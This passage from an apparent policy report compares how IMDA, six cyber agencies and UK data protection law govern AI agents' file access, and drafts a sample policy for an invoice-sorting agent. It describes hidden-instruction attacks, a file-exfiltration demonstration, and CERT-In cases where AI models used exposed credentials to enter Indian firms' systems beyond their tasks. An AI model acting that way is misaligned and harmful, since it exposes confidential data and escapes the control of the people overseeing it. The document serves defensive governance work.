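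The agencies recommend defending against hidden instructions by filtering what goes into the model and giving agents separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with strict controls on what passes between them. For example, an agent that reads invoices from strangers could be given no way to send anything. This helps only if the second agent treats the first one's summary as untrusted, because the summary can still contain a hidden instruction.

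### The ICO and UK data protection law

The ICO considers how agents affect the people whose data they read. Gillham and Luo (2026), two lawyers, say its main concerns are transparency, human oversight, data minimisation and purpose creep (using data for something other than the reason it was collected). In one of the ICO's scenarios for the next few years, agents "working as intended" reduce people's privacy by accessing large amounts of personal data, according to Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI*.

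That scenario closely matches the folder of 200 files, which involved no malfunction or attack. The next steps the ICO first announced were less relevant to it. They included workshops with industry and new guidance on automated decision-making, but an agent that opens a personnel file while looking for an invoice may not be making a decision about anyone.

Until the promised guidance appears, organisations have to apply the general law. UK data protection law lets them use only the personal data that a purpose requires, and keep it only as long as they need it. A firm whose agent opened a personnel file to check whether it was an invoice would struggle to show that it needed the contents. The firm could have stored personnel files where the agent could not open them, even if the agent had no other way to tell what the file was.

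The law covers only personal data, and an unpublished manuscript or a client's price list can be highly confidential while containing little of it.

### The nine points compared

The cases of leaks, attacks and unclear rules point to nine matters that guidance on agents should settle. The table compares IMDA's framework, the six agencies' guide and UK data protection law, used here in place of the ICO's unfinished guidance.

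| Point | IMDA | Six cyber agencies | UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of read access | Advised: the minimum data for the task | Advised: exact resources, operations and times | Required: only the personal data the purpose needs |
| Record of files opened | Advised: log actions; ask vendors for access history | Advised: log what the agent retrieved | Absent as a specific rule |
| Every recipient of the data | Advised in part: ask vendors how they handle data | Advised in part: approve each tool and component | Required in part: tell people the recipients or types of recipient |
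| Confidential files kept apart from untrusted content | Advised in part: trace how untrusted data could spread | Advised in part: separate agents by function | Absent as a specific rule |
| Who may change instructions and memory | Advised in part: a process for managing changes | Advised in part: no agent may change its own privileges | Absent as a specific rule |
| Retention and deletion | Advised in part: ask vendors how they store data | Absent | Required: no longer than necessary |
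| Approval of outside transmission | Advised: before sending communications | Advised: before network egress | Absent, though a provider acting for the firm needs a contract |
| Notice to the people exposed | Not in its summary of recommendations | Absent | Required if a breach is likely to put them at high risk |
| AI-use disclosure | Advised in part: tell the agent's users what it can access | Absent | Required only for some automated decisions |

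Even where the table marks a specific rule as absent, UK law imposes a general duty to keep personal data secure. After a leak, a regulator could use that duty to criticise a firm that let one agent read both personnel files and documents from strangers, but the duty would give the firm little help beforehand.

The two security texts give much more guidance on what happens before and during a session than on what happens afterwards to the text the agent has read. The owner would have found advice in both to narrow the agent's access, and an organisation that followed either would have some record of what the agent read. The six agencies discuss how long credentials should last and how to store logs efficiently, but not how long a provider may keep a client's letter.

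Many of the partial entries come close to a usable rule. IMDA, for example, recommends "taint tracing", or mapping every route by which untrusted data could move through a system. A firm with this map has most of the information it needs to decide which folders an agent should never have open together. IMDA could add that decision as the next step.

The guidance barely addresses what rules on disclosing AI use need. IMDA wants an agent's users to know what the agent can do and which data it can access. That information would help an author or a lawyer write an accurate disclosure, but the people who rely on the disclosure are readers, judges and clients. None of the three texts requires anyone to tell them which files an agent opened.

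### The Indian firms and the problem of notice

A duty to notify people is useful only if someone knows what happened, and CERT-In's October advisory describes cases in which the affected organisations did not know.

Several AI companies told CERT-In that their models, during research and evaluation on the internet, had reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application settings and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. All of this went beyond their assigned tasks.

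No affected organisation noticed the agents' access. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) reports that every case came to light only because the AI company disclosed it after an internal review. CERT-In also found that agents had worked out and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. An organisation that hadn't noticed the first access had no reason to change the credential before the next.

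CERT-In did not name the AI companies or the organisations, so readers have to rely on its advisory instead of the companies' own reports. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) mentions similar incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed earlier in the year, but does not link them to the Indian cases.

Unlike the agent that sorted invoices, these agents had access that nobody had granted. No employee had connected a folder or chosen a product, so rules about what staff may give an agent would have made no difference. CERT-In calls the underlying weaknesses "conventional", and conventional security, such as keeping passwords out of published code, would have blocked their access.

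The cases are still the best available evidence about notice, because they show who is likely to know what an agent has done. The AI companies had records of their models' actions, but the organisations apparently had nothing that alerted them. The same is largely true when an agent has permission. Its transcript and the provider's systems record each file it opens, but the clients whose files they are have no access to either.

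The information also has to pass through intermediaries to reach the people it concerns. In India, the AI company told CERT-In, and someone would still have had to tell the people named in the records. The Straits Times describes the companies' disclosures as voluntary and mentions no notice to those people. If the companies had said nothing, their victims would probably still not know.

Existing deadlines only partly solve this. CERT-In's 2022 Directions give organisations six hours to report an incident after they notice it or hear about it from someone else. The second trigger suits agents, since news of an incident often comes from outside the organisation. But the report goes to CERT-In rather than to the people affected. UK law requires an organisation to tell the ICO about most personal data breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, and to tell the people affected when the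 risk to them is high.

Guidance on agents could add a duty for each organisation involved to report unauthorised file reads. A provider that finds one would tell its customer or the organisation affected, and that organisation would tell the person to whom it owes confidentiality. The duty should start when anyone in the chain learns of the read, even if no harm has followed.

A notice requirement shouldn't cover every unnecessary read, however. If an agent opens an extra file and the text goes only to a provider that the client has accepted, a letter to the client may cause more worry than it prevents. A firm that sent dozens of such letters would teach its clients to ignore them. Notice makes most sense when a file reaches a recipient the duty of confidentiality doesn't allow, or when its owner had refused any use of AI, as client B did in the law firm example. The firm can log other unnecessary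 reads and answer honestly if someone asks about them.

### A sample policy for the folder

The policy below applies the nine points to the professional who wants an agent to sort her invoices. It assumes that her duty allows her to send the invoices to the agent's provider. She fills in the square brackets.

A firm's policy for using an AI agent to sort invoices could set these rules. Staff copy the invoices into a new folder, connect only that folder, and keep all other files where the agent's account cannot open them. Before the first session, they put a harmless test file outside the folder, ask the agent to open it, and check that it fails. Before each session, they save a dated list of the folder's files, assume that the agent read all of them, and keep the list as long as the client's file. The agent may send text only to one named provider under the firm's business contract, and staff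 switch off web access, search and add-ons. They put documents from unknown senders in a second folder, sort them in a separate session, and never connect both folders at once. Only one named person may change the agent's instructions, skills or settings. Staff switch its memory off and never start it in the Downloads folder. They use an account with standard retention of 30 days or less, note any exceptions, and delete local transcripts after checking the work, unless a court or client requires the firm to keep them. The agent has no email account and no account that can publish, and a person reads each document before sending it. If a client's file reaches anyone other than that provider, or reaches an AI provider against the client's wishes, the firm tells the client within two working days, or by any shorter legal deadline. It names the file, the recipient and the date, and says what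 it has asked the recipient to delete. When a client, court or journal requires a statement on AI use, the firm gives the product and model, the dates, the files the agent could open, the recipients, what the agent did, and what a person checked.

If she recognises 40 invoices and copies them into the new folder, the agent can open only those and cannot open the three confidential files.

Point 2 replaces a detailed log with the cautious assumption that the agent opened every file it could. The agent may have opened only 35 of the files, but as long as the boundary in point 1 holds, a list of the files it could open will include every file it did open. The folder has to be small for this method to be useful. If she connected all 200 files, she would have to assume that the provider had received all of them, and the list would be little help in deciding whom to notify.

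The test in point 1 comes from IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the personal assistant program used in *Agents of Chaos*. IMDA tells organisations to check that the restrictions work by attempting forbidden actions before they deploy the program. The test takes about a minute and would reveal the common mistake of protecting a file from one of the agent's tools but not another.

An attack is still possible under the policy. PromptArmor's demonstration sent a file through the provider's own address to an attacker's account, and switching off the web would not necessarily prevent that. She would lose some invoices in such an attack, but not the confidential files.

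### Whether detailed rules date too quickly

One objection to a policy this specific is that it will soon be out of date. IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework four months after the first version, incorporating feedback from more than 60 companies, and it calls the framework a living document. A regulator can revise a document on its website that often, but courts and professional bodies usually can't, and the people who have to follow their rules couldn't keep up if they did.

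We can check how the sample policy would have aged if the professional had adopted it in January 2026. Since then, Claude Code has made auto mode the default, Anthropic has started keeping text from its most capable models for 30 days even under zero-retention agreements, and Cowork has moved new tasks on individual plans to Anthropic's servers.

None of the three changes would have required her to reword the policy. The first would not have affected it, because none of its protections depends on approval prompts. The second would have mattered only if she had chosen a stricter limit than 30 days in point 6. After the third, she should have repeated the test in point 1, because the agent was now working from a different computer.

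It would have survived because most of the points describe where information goes, and few depend on how a product works. Names of settings and commands change much faster, so she can keep those on a separate dated sheet and review it when the product changes, much as Minnesota's security staff review a vendor's updates.

The Indian cases suggest a harder version of the objection, because those agents found exposed credentials and used them to go beyond what their tasks allowed. If everyday agents became more inclined to do this, a policy built around one folder would become less effective, however well worded. The cyber agencies recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get past their safeguards. Repeating the test-file check after each major update is a modest way to do this. The check can show that a boundary has stopped working, but not that an agent with a leaked password would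 stay inside it, so she should also keep passwords out of any folder the agent can read.

### Whether small organisations can carry them out

The other objection is that only large organisations can follow such rules, and much of the official guidance supports it. IMDA's case studies include a drug company with 75,000 employees, one of Southeast Asia's largest banks and an accounting network that operates in 137 territories. The cyber agencies recommend giving every agent a cryptographic identity and running several independent monitoring systems, neither of which a law firm with two partners and no IT staff will do.

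Some official advice is simpler, but following it means giving up much of the benefit of using an agent. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review, approve and monitor what the agents do. A student can follow that easily, but a lawyer or a therapist, whose files are nearly all confidential, could hardly use an agent for work at all. CERT-In has published 15 basic security controls for small businesses, which at least shows that a regulator can write a shorter list for them.

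Most of the sample policy consists of decisions the professional makes once, such as which account to use and which connections to switch off. In each session she then copies some files and saves a list, which probably takes ten minutes. That is worth it for a task that might otherwise take an afternoon, but not for a two-minute task, which she should do herself.

Some of the points remain beyond a small organisation's control. A sole practitioner can't check whether the provider has deleted her text. IMDA's advice to demand disclosures and access logs from vendors suits a bank, whose departure a vendor would notice, but a sole practitioner has to accept the standard terms.

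Official guidance should make vendors responsible for these points. An agent program opens the files itself, so it could show the user a plain-language list of them at the end of each session, without their contents. A vendor could also publish one page that lists every recipient of a user's text and how long each keeps it. Large customers can already negotiate for such information, and if regulators asked for it on everyone's behalf, a two-partner firm would get it too.
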